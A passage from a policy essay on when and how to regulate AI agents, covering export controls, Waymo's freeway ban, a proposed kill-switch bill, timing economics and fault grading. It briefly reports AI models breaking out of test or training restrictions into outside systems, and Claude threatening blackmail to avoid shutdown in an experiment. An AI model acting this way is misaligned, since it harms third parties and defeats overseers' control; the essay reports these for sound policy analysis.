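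The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic has promised to give officials early access to test its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about significant weaknesses.

Like the Italian order, the directive ended with the product back on the market and better protected. But it was disruptive, because every customer lost both models, including those who used them to defend computer systems. If Anthropic is right that rival models could do the same things, attackers lost little, because they could use those instead. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, a milder request had already failed.

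The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had consistently held that using software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

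### Waymo's freeway restriction

California chose a narrower restriction in November 2026. On 11 November, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week across its markets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

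On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but it had already had one chance to fix the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June, which said its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, and its cars drove into work zones again.

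Waymo can return to California's freeways when it shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 18 November, the restriction was still in force and the DMV had set no timetable for Waymo's return. By then Waymo had also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but it continued to test there with specialists behind the wheel.

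The company's safety record does not settle whether the DMV was right. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. That average covers many kinds of driving, and a car can be safer than a person overall and still be dangerous to a road crew working behind a line of cones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so results from older miles may not apply to the current cars. Limiting where the cars can drive let the DMV address the specific danger while keeping the benefit on city streets.

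A similar limit could allow an agent to clean sales contacts but keep it out of medical records. Such a limit works only if someone can enforce it. Waymo can program its cars to stay off freeways because they can distinguish a freeway from a side street. Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from American ones, so a restriction on some users became a shutdown for all of them. The DMV also had an advantage because it could rewrite one condition of Waymo's permit, whereas Commerce had to adapt a trade law to a product it had never licensed.

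### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu takes the June directive as proof that the federal government needs powers designed for AI. He argues that the government had "no graduated options" between inaction and a shutdown with worldwide effects, and had to invent a procedure during an emergency. Commerce did take one intermediate step by letting approved organisations return to Mythos 5, but only after two weeks.

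In July 2026 Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that offer them as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

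The Secretary of Homeland Security, who would write the detailed rules, would have to consider requiring the ability to take a wider range of steps:

- slow the system down, or limit its users or computing power;
- disable or restrict one of its capabilities;
- suspend it;
- shut it down;
- move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

In an emergency, the Secretary could order a company to act, but only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing and the Secretary had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20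 million a day.

Lieu describes the approach as "restrict first", with shutdown only when nothing less will work. But the bill would not require the Secretary to try a milder step before ordering a shutdown. It would require an order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the June directive and to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. The bill's emergency power might not have covered either case. Researchers had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but nothing in either side's account clearly meets the definition of a covered incident. The OpenAI model was taking a test, and lawyers could argue over whether the break-in counted as part of the test.

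Supporters compare the bill with ordinary product safety law. Lieu points out that American regulators already recall unsafe cars and order contaminated food off the shelves. His office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. That result doesn't show who voters think should decide when to use that ability.

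The June directive gave critics reason to worry about political abuse. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against a company already in conflict with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* criticises private, one-off directives because they leave industry and the public unable to judge the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but based on an outside assessment and with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

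The bill would provide some of that protection. It defines the incidents that justify an order, requires a report to Congress and allows an appeal to a federal court. But no outside assessor would have to confirm that an incident had occurred. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond within five days. The order would stay in force during that time. The definition of loss of control also sets no minimum harm, so it could include a model that changed a safety setting without permission and hurt nobody. This leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion.

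The bill also would not apply to the wholesaler's supplier, which earns far too little, although it could apply to the company whose model the supplier uses. And a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot switch off copies that people have downloaded, which would remain available to anyone looking for a replacement.

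## Deciding whether to act now or wait

A legislature that prefers required safeguards to a ban still has to decide when to require them. It can act now, based on evidence from tools that change from month to month, or wait until it knows more about how they fail. Dots and Muse have been available for about three months, so nobody has a full year's record of what goes wrong with either.

### The argument for waiting

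A rule written for the AI agents of 2026 could fail to suit later tools. In early 2023, most people knew AI tools as chatbots, and the obvious safeguard to require was a notice under each answer saying that it might be wrong. That notice doesn't help a wholesaler whose agent alters 6,000 records while nobody is watching. Similarly, requiring a person to approve every change suits a tool that makes twenty changes a day. For 6,000 changes, it may be safer to write them all to a draft and let the manager inspect a sample, but a supplier that has to collect 6,000 approvals anyway has little reason to build the draft.

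National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) makes the same point about AI law in general. Rules based on today's models may become obsolete or, worse, hinder safer approaches. They are also hard to remove, because interest groups defend the status quo and legislators defend their reputations. Firms that have paid to comply do not want their competitors excused, and auditors want to keep selling the required checks.

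The cost also falls more heavily on small firms. If a rule costs every supplier $300,000, that is about three cents for each of Muse's accounts. A twelve-person firm with 1,000 wholesalers as customers would need $300 from each. Some small firms would give up, leaving the market to the companies that could afford the rule, whether or not their safeguards were better.

Legal risk can discourage invention too. Gans (2024) cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. But a fall in patents does not measure how many useful implants patients lost. And the threat in that case came from lawsuits, which opponents of a mandate would rely on instead.

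User expectations give a further reason to wait, because much of product safety law depends on them. American courts have often asked whether a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. These tests are easy to apply to a kettle. Everyone knows the water will be hot, so a label saying so is unnecessary, but everyone also expects to be able to hold the handle, so a handle that burns is a defect.

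People do not yet share an understanding of how AI agents should carry out instructions. When a sales manager types "remove the dead accounts", the manager may or may not expect to see a list before anything is deleted. If most managers expect one, a tool that deletes the accounts immediately is defective. But if most come to treat an agent like an experienced clerk, they will find the list a nuisance and click past it, and may get into the habit of clicking past warnings that matter. Until people's habits settle, a regulator who writes either design into law is guessing what users will expect.

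### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can avoid a technology's bad effects only if it knows about them while it can still change the technology. Early on, it can make changes but does not know which ones it needs. By the time it knows, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming", as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018).

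Part of the difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and that groups with an interest in keeping it emerge. In three years the wholesaler may no longer employ anyone who can clean the records by hand, and its supplier may have built several more products that rely on a login with full access. A rule restricting the login would then break all of them, and both the supplier and its customers would oppose it.

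Collingridge's dilemma can support waiting, because a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, or acting now, because the technology is hard to change later. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list his other remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and choosing technology that still performs tolerably after a mistake. He also thought that many small units left a society more room to change course than a few large ones. On that view, a rule that drives out small suppliers does extra damage by making later corrections harder.

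There are two good objections to waiting. Harm continues in the meantime, and some of it falls on people like the traders with false orders, who never agreed to help gather evidence. Problems also become harder to correct later, for the reasons Collingridge gave.

The argument from expectations has its own weakness, because people get used to whatever firms sell. If agents spend three years deleting records without asking, the ordinary user will come to expect it. A court that applies those expectations will then find no defect, and the firms will in effect have set their own standard. Third parties' expectations, however, are already settled. The daughter whose account the tool merged into her father's expects her bills to reach her, and experience with agents won't change that. Unsettled expectations are therefore a good reason to delay rules about the confirmations and warnings that users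 see, but a poor reason to delay rules that protect third parties.

### Calculating whether to wait

A legislator can compare the two costs directly. Acting now is better if

λ × L × e × T > C × T + q × R

The left side is the harm the rule would prevent during the delay. The right side is the rule's cost over the same period, plus the expected cost of correcting it if it turns out to be wrong. The figures here are invented.

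| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Avoidable incidents a year | 40 |
| L | Loss per incident | $200,000 |
| e | Share of the loss that the rule averts | 0.5 |
| T | Years of delay | 1.5 |
| C | Yearly cost of the rule, including lost benefits | $2 million |
| q | Chance that the rule proves wrong | 0.3 |
| R | Cost of correcting a wrong rule | $5 million |

The rule would prevent $6 million of harm. It would cost $3 million to run for eighteen months, and the expected cost of correction is $1.5 million, for a total of $4.5 million. This is less than the harm prevented, so the legislature should act. If each incident cost only $50,000, the rule would prevent $1.5 million of harm and the legislature should wait. The harm prevented equals the total cost when an incident costs $150,000.

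The length of the delay also matters. If each incident causes $200,000 of harm, the rule prevents $4 million of harm a year and costs $2 million, so each year of waiting loses $2 million in net benefit. Waiting also saves an expected $1.5 million in correction costs if the legislature learns enough in the meantime to get the rule right. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if good evidence will arrive within nine months. If each incident causes $50,000 of harm, the rule costs more than it saves every year, however long the legislature waits to adopt it.

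Collingridge's warning about late control can easily be added to the formula. Suppose that waiting lets suppliers build products they must later redesign, at an extra cost of $1.5 million. Acting now avoids that cost, so it belongs on the left side, and the break-even loss falls from $150,000 to $100,000.

Filling in real numbers is much harder. Few firms have to report incidents, so λ is mostly guesswork. If the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 80 incidents a year, the harm prevented in the first example could be anywhere from $3 million to $12 million, and either acting now or waiting could be the better choice. People will also disagree about q, since legislators would fix any flaw in a rule that they were sure of. Even so, the formula helps people identify what they disagree about. If two people agree on every figure except q, they can discuss how the rule is drafted instead of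 the general merits of regulation.

### Losses that nobody can undo

The calculation works best when incidents are frequent and of similar size. One rare, enormous loss can change the result. In the case where each incident costs $50,000, the legislature should wait, but adding a small chance of a billion-dollar disaster, half of which the rule would avert, could make it better to act now.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Harm the rule prevents in 18 months | Cost of acting | Decision |
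|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | Wait |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.25 million | $4.5 million | Wait |
| 1 in 250 | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | Either |
| 1 in 100 | $9 million | $4.5 million | Act |

The decision depends on whether the annual chance of a disaster is closer to one in 100 or one in 1,000, and regulators will not learn which by waiting. The chance of going eighteen months without a disaster is about 98.5% in the first case and 99.85% in the second, so a quiet period is almost no evidence for either.

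Waiting too long can also be harder to undo than acting too soon. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, though not without some loss, but nobody can take back patients' records once strangers have copied them or recall a dangerous model that people have downloaded. It is therefore worth accepting some extra burden to keep the choice open, a benefit economists call option value.

This reasoning has limits. If imagining a catastrophe were enough to justify a ban, any new tool could be banned. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example when a patient dies because a hospital could not use a tool that would have caught an error. A legislator should want a plausible account of how the disaster would happen and some reason to think the proposed rule would make it less likely.

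### What economists' models add

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the timing problem for a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster at an unknown date, and if it does, some sectors that use it cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the new technology has become.

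A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster now, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back, multiplied by everything it would lose from then on. Those future losses include both the continuing damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

Society becomes more optimistic the longer it goes without a disaster. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if it is, it will take two years to arrive on average. The chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 11% after eighteen months without one, and to 3% after four years. Society learns a lot by waiting in this case because a disaster that is coming usually arrives soon. If it took 50 years on average, four years without a disaster would lower the estimate only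 from 20% to 19%.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual. Under fairly weak conditions, it should start slowly and speed up only when society is fairly sure that there will be no disaster. When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly, because faster improvement also makes the disaster worse, and the eventual gains are so large that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

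Unlike the formula above, the model does not set a single adoption date for the whole economy. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage adopt first. The wholesaler could use an agent on its sales contacts now, while a hospital waited to use the same agent on allergy records. Firms that do not bear all the damage will adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impossible, banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen can still help. However, the model covers only who uses the technology and when. It leaves out safeguards such as backups and limited logins, which might let the hospital start sooner.

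It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his argument that some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess without real use. Slowing adoption therefore delays the evidence as well as the harm. Delay makes little sense if people can withdraw the technology or repair the damage later, and more sense if they cannot.

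Each is right about some agents. The wholesaler's supplier will learn most about bad merges by letting real customers use the tool, and those mistakes can be undone from a backup. But nobody should rely on customer use to find out whether an agent can shut down a power station.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology both by expanding its use and by waiting. The firm is more eager to expand than society would like. It may also know more than the regulator, who cannot tell how much more. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping the technology's scale and revising the cap as evidence comes in.

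The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, based only on what it knows. If the firm knows of a danger that the regulator has missed, it can stay below the cap, so its extra knowledge can only make things safer. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that policies without a hard limit could turn out arbitrarily badly in the worst case. The result depends on the assumption that nobody can reverse an expansion, which is true of downloaded models but less so of an agent running on its developer's servers.

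### Cookie banners and seat belts

People who warn about early rules usually have cookie banners in mind. In 2009 the EU amended its privacy law to require websites to get visitors' consent before storing most cookies, the small files that can track people from site to site. Websites complied with pop-up banners, which many people click away without reading. A single browser setting might have protected privacy better with much less annoyance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would let people set their preferences once. By then, an industry had developed to sell consent software for the banners.

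The EU erred partly by choosing a method before anyone knew how people would respond to hundreds of requests. But the law also set no deadline for checking whether the method worked. A review after three years would probably have found the problem.

Seat belts are an example of the harm that waiting can do. American carmakers offered belts as an option in the 1950s, but federal rules did not require them in all new cars until 1968. By then, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. The US road safety agency estimates that lap and shoulder belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by 45%. In the formula, λ, L and e were all high, while a belt cost little and there was little about it to get wrong. Because cars last so long, people were still driving cars without belts well into the 1970s. Developers can update an agent overnight, so a late rule for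 agents would reach existing users much faster.

An early rule in the same history failed because regulators misjudged what drivers would put up with. It required 1974 models to have a device that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended the requirement that same year. A decade later, only about one American in seven wore a belt, and New York became the first state to require wearing one. The expectations argument is strongest for safeguards like this device, which need the user to cooperate every time.

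### The EU's deferral

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and set later dates for most of its requirements. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, were to comply from 2 August 2026. As that date approached, companies still lacked the harmonised technical standards for proving compliance. Industry and member states complained, and the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

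According to the law firm Cooley, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems.

The EU's delay supports part of the argument for waiting. The EU set a date for the duties before the standards for meeting them were ready, so firms that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to. Firms that did nothing gained from the delay and may expect another one next time. But nobody found that the duties themselves were mistaken, and a legislature can plan for late standards without giving up the rule.

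The delay will also have effects after December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems that reach the market before that date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and change as little as possible. People who encounter those systems could go without the protection for years, so T is longer than sixteen months here.

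The EU postponed only some of its AI rules. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models followed that August. The EU also kept the August 2026 date for most of the transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

### Colorado

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations". He warned that the law imposed a complex compliance regime and needed refinement before it took effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the start date moved from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

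Colorado's AI law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April 2026. The legal news site LawFuel reports that this was the department's first attempt to have a court strike down a state AI law. Three days later, a federal judge put enforcement on hold. The legislature then passed a narrower replacement, 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May.

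Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that Colorado's new law drops the old law's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The new law focuses on giving people affected by automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing a right to an explanation of a bad outcome and to a human review. It could cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not the wholesaler's record-cleaning tool. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed on 20 November that the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

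Opponents of early rules can point out that Colorado's first attempt was too complicated to survive. Correcting it cost firms fairly little because they had not yet had to comply. The main drawback was that Coloradans will have waited more than two and a half years for any protection, about as long as if the legislature had done nothing until 2026. Because the old law never took effect, nobody knows whether its impact assessments would have prevented any harm.

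Colorado's decision also rested on more than the evidence about AI. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own. A government that waits to learn from other governments' rules may find that those rules are delayed too.

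### Australia

In September 2024 the Australian government consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, said that Australians wanted stronger protections (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). In December 2025 the government put the guardrails on hold (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*) and decided to rely on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute. The department's *Keep Australians safe* promised that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. The ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, objected that the government's own consultation had found existing laws inadequate.

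In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into a section of an Australian health statistics website that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans, not yet law, for mandatory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists the planned duties for frontier developers, which include security controls, risk assessments, outside evaluation of models and incident reporting.

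The pause can't fairly be blamed for the break-in, because the 2024 proposals were about AI in high-risk settings and might not have applied to a prototype that a foreign company was still training. Waiting let Australia design a rule for a danger that few people had in mind in 2024. But the new plans don't address the risks of using AI in sensitive work. They cover the developers of the most advanced models, while the guardrails would also have covered organisations that use AI in such work.

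The three months of silence are harder to excuse. Regulators can require prompt reporting of break-ins without knowing how agents will develop or what users expect. Australia could have introduced that requirement in 2024 with very little risk of getting it wrong.

Albanese argued for speed on other grounds in a July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*. He said Australia had to set its terms before companies built their data centres, because it could not reopen negotiations afterwards. This is Collingridge's point about late control, and it is convincing for buildings and power lines. In the same speech, Albanese rejected trying to legislate for every possible risk, which he thought would drive investment away.

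### Britain

Britain has made more progress on international agreement than on domestic law. In 2023 it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and other governments signed a joint declaration on the risks of AI. In 2024 a new British government promised to legislate for the most powerful models, but it then delayed the bill despite calls for one from some members of Parliament. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, which gives it another opportunity to seek common principles with other countries before it legislates.

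International principles can sensibly come before a national law, because most of the leading developers are foreign and one set of principles would spare them from meeting twenty different sets. But a country that waits for others no longer controls T. If Britain waits for an agreement during its G20 presidency and then drafts a bill, the law would be unlikely to take effect before 2028. In the example with $200,000 incidents, waiting stopped being worthwhile after nine months. A country can also act alone with some success, as Italy did when it got OpenAI to change its practices within a month. Britain could require incident reports now and still negotiate about the rest.

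### Expiry dates, review triggers and staged duties

An *expiry date* ends a rule on a set day unless the legislature renews it. This makes a mistake less costly to correct, because nobody has to assemble a majority for repeal. Suppose it cuts the cost of correction in the example from $5 million to $1 million. The total cost of acting then falls from $4.5 million to $3.3 million, and the break-even loss falls from $150,000 to $110,000. If an incident costs $130,000, the legislature should act now only if the rule has an expiry date.

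Good rules can expire too, if the legislature is busy or a lobby is strong. Firms may also do the minimum to comply with a rule they expect to expire. If that lowered the share of harm averted from 0.5 to 0.4, the break-even loss would rise again to $137,500, eliminating most of the advantage. The expiry date should be far enough away for firms to take the rule seriously, and somebody has to collect evidence before then.

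According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a firm that breaks Colorado's new AI law will have 60 days to correct the violation until 1 January 2030, when this grace period ends, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This gives firms time to learn the rule while it is new, but they must still follow it.

A *review trigger* brings a rule into force when harm reaches a certain level, rather than on a set date. The legislature passes the rule in advance and can use the formula to set that level. If each incident costs $50,000 and the other figures stay the same, acting becomes worthwhile at 120 incidents a year, so the law could make the safeguards compulsory once the yearly count passes 120. This would commit the legislature to a point at which it will stop waiting, which Australia's promise to intervene if necessary did not do.

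If a rule takes effect only after a set number of incidents, regulators must require firms to report incidents from the start. If firms report only half of them, a rule meant to take effect after 120 incidents should take effect after 60 reports. This approach also doesn't work for rare disasters, because the first incident may be the one the rule was supposed to prevent. For that kind of harm, the rule has to take effect earlier, for example when a test shows that a model can break into a hospital's network.

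*Staged duties* begin with the measures regulators are least likely to get wrong. Incident reports and a working way to stop the tool would be useful under almost any future design. Rules about when an agent must ask for confirmation could come later, when there is more evidence of what users expect and which requests they ignore.

The dates of later stages should depend on when the technical standards are ready, with a final deadline in case they never are. The deadline is essential because companies often help to write standards and could otherwise postpone their own duties by working slowly. The Commission's original proposal for delaying the AI Act worked this way, but the EU adopted fixed dates.

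Businesses want firm dates as well. Colorado's attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust to the new law. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, replies that this statement does not bind the attorney general and gives firms nothing to plan around. He asks for twelve months after the final rules appear, or at least staged dates that put the duties with the greatest effect first, such as human review. The Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, but a written timetable would also help the people the law protects, because they would know when they can rely on it.

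A regulator can limit how many people use a tool and raise the limit in stages in the same way, following Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap. It might let a new purchasing agent place orders for 10,000 users at first, raise the limit to 100,000 after three months with few false orders, and hold it there if complaints increase. The developer would learn from real use while the number of traders at risk stayed small. Such a limit would be hard on a small developer that needs to grow quickly, and it would be pointless for a tool that can do serious damage with only one user.

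## Grading how much harm a tool could do

A regulator who wants to treat dangerous tools more strictly than harmless ones needs a consequence grade, which rates how bad a tool's plausible failures would be without its safeguards.

Counting safeguards too early in the grading would hide why they are needed. Suppose a regulator gives the wholesaler's agent a low grade because the supplier keeps nightly backups. The low grade exempts the supplier from having to keep backups, so the supplier stops paying for them. The agent keeps its low grade even though nobody can restore what it deletes.

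The regulator also has to decide what counts as a safeguard. A workable rule is to lower a tool's grade for abilities it lacks, but not for abilities that somebody has switched off. If the record-cleaning software has no delete function, deletions are not a plausible failure. If it has one that the wholesaler's login blocks, a different login could restore it.

### Five factors

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies how to use AI responsibly, argues that the risk from an agent's failures depends on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the agent's design lets it do. A regulator can turn this into five factors.

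*Severity* is the worst plausible harm to one person. It ranges from a tool misspelling someone's name in the minutes of a meeting to a patient dying because an agent removed an allergy from her record.

*The number of people affected* is how many people one fault can reach before somebody stops it. An agent that books the wrong restaurant spoils dinner for four people. A fault in an agent with ten million accounts could harm thousands of people in a morning because every account uses the same software, whereas a thousand clerks would rarely all misread a rule the same way on the same day.

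*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the harm, and how much money or effort that would take. A clerk can easily correct a wrong address, but nobody can make a medical file private again after a stranger has read it. Financial harm is usually somewhere in between. If a buyer's deposit goes to the wrong account, a bank can return the money but can't recover the flat the buyer lost as a result.

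*Speed relative to human reaction* compares how fast the harm grows with how fast people notice it and act. A tool that drafts one letter an hour is at the low end, and one that deletes 6,000 records in minutes is at the high end. Slow harm can also grow faster than people respond if it is hard to notice. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that it might take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. If nobody checks, an agent that corrupts ten addresses a day will have corrupted 1,000 after a hundred days.

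*Harm to third parties* is low when the user bears the whole loss, for example when her agent buys the wrong kettle with her money, and high when the loss falls on other people, such as the traders who received false orders.

### Why the model's ability is a poor substitute

How much harm a tool could do depends largely on what it is able to control. A crude program that sets the dose on a hospital pump can kill someone, while even the most able model can do little harm if it can only suggest titles for a slide show. Grading the model inside the tool would be easier, because developers already publish test scores for their models. But if a law required more safeguards for every improvement in the model, the wholesaler's supplier might save money by using a worse one, which would usually merge more records by mistake.

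A tool's ability also varies across tasks and settings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude, its AI model, run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The experiments were in 2025, and current models would probably run the machine better. Still, a single ability score could not have predicted such different results from one system in two offices.

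General ability still matters because a capable agent can do things its deployer did not foresee. Gardhouse and colleagues describe another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude had a broad goal and access to a simulated company's email. It read that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless they changed their minds. Anyone grading that tool as an email assistant would have thought of misdirected messages, but probably not of blackmail. Srikumar similarly argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that relying on constraints alone assumes people can predict the failures.

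One answer is to grade a capable agent on the harm it could do to anything it can reach, including things outside its assigned job. Suppose the wholesaler's mailbox contains an old message with the payroll password. An ordinary duplicate-finding program will never use the password, but a capable agent might, so the agent's grade should include possible damage to the payroll.

### How engineers grade faults in cars

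Carmakers already have a method for grading faults in ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, first published in 2011. The standard is voluntary, but according to Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, carmakers require it of their suppliers by contract.

Engineers classify each dangerous fault in a car by severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is whether the driver or anyone else could react in time to avoid the harm, and a higher controllability class means less control.

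| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
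| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Together the classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous design and testing. Some combinations are rated only QM, for "quality management". The Federal Transit Administration, a US agency that studied the method for buses, says ordinary quality management should be enough for these combinations. In the table below, S, E and C stand for severity, exposure and controllability.

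| Severity and controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1, C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2, C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S2, C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2, C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3, C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3, C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3, C3 | A | B | C | D |

The table sets the level by the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A fault rated class 0 on any of the three needs no level.

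*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), a report from the US road safety agency NHTSA, applies the method to systems that keep a car in the middle of its lane. In one example, a car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway when the system fails to steer enough. The car leaves the road and hits something solid. The crash could kill, so the severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in these driving conditions, so the exposure is E4. The driver has stopped paying attention and cannot take over in time, so the controllability is C3. The total is 10, which gives level D.

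NHTSA gives the same fault only a B if the car's design keeps the driver engaged, the table's rating for a possibly fatal crash in a common situation that the driver can easily control. The agency cites one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after an alert, and others in which drivers took about ten seconds to refocus on the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 300 metres in ten seconds.

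An attentive driver helps less when the system steers too hard, and NHTSA still grades that fault D. Some cars limit the steering force so that the driver can overpower the system, but NHTSA did not assume any such limit. Engineers grade a fault before they take such measures into account.

#### What carries over to AI tools

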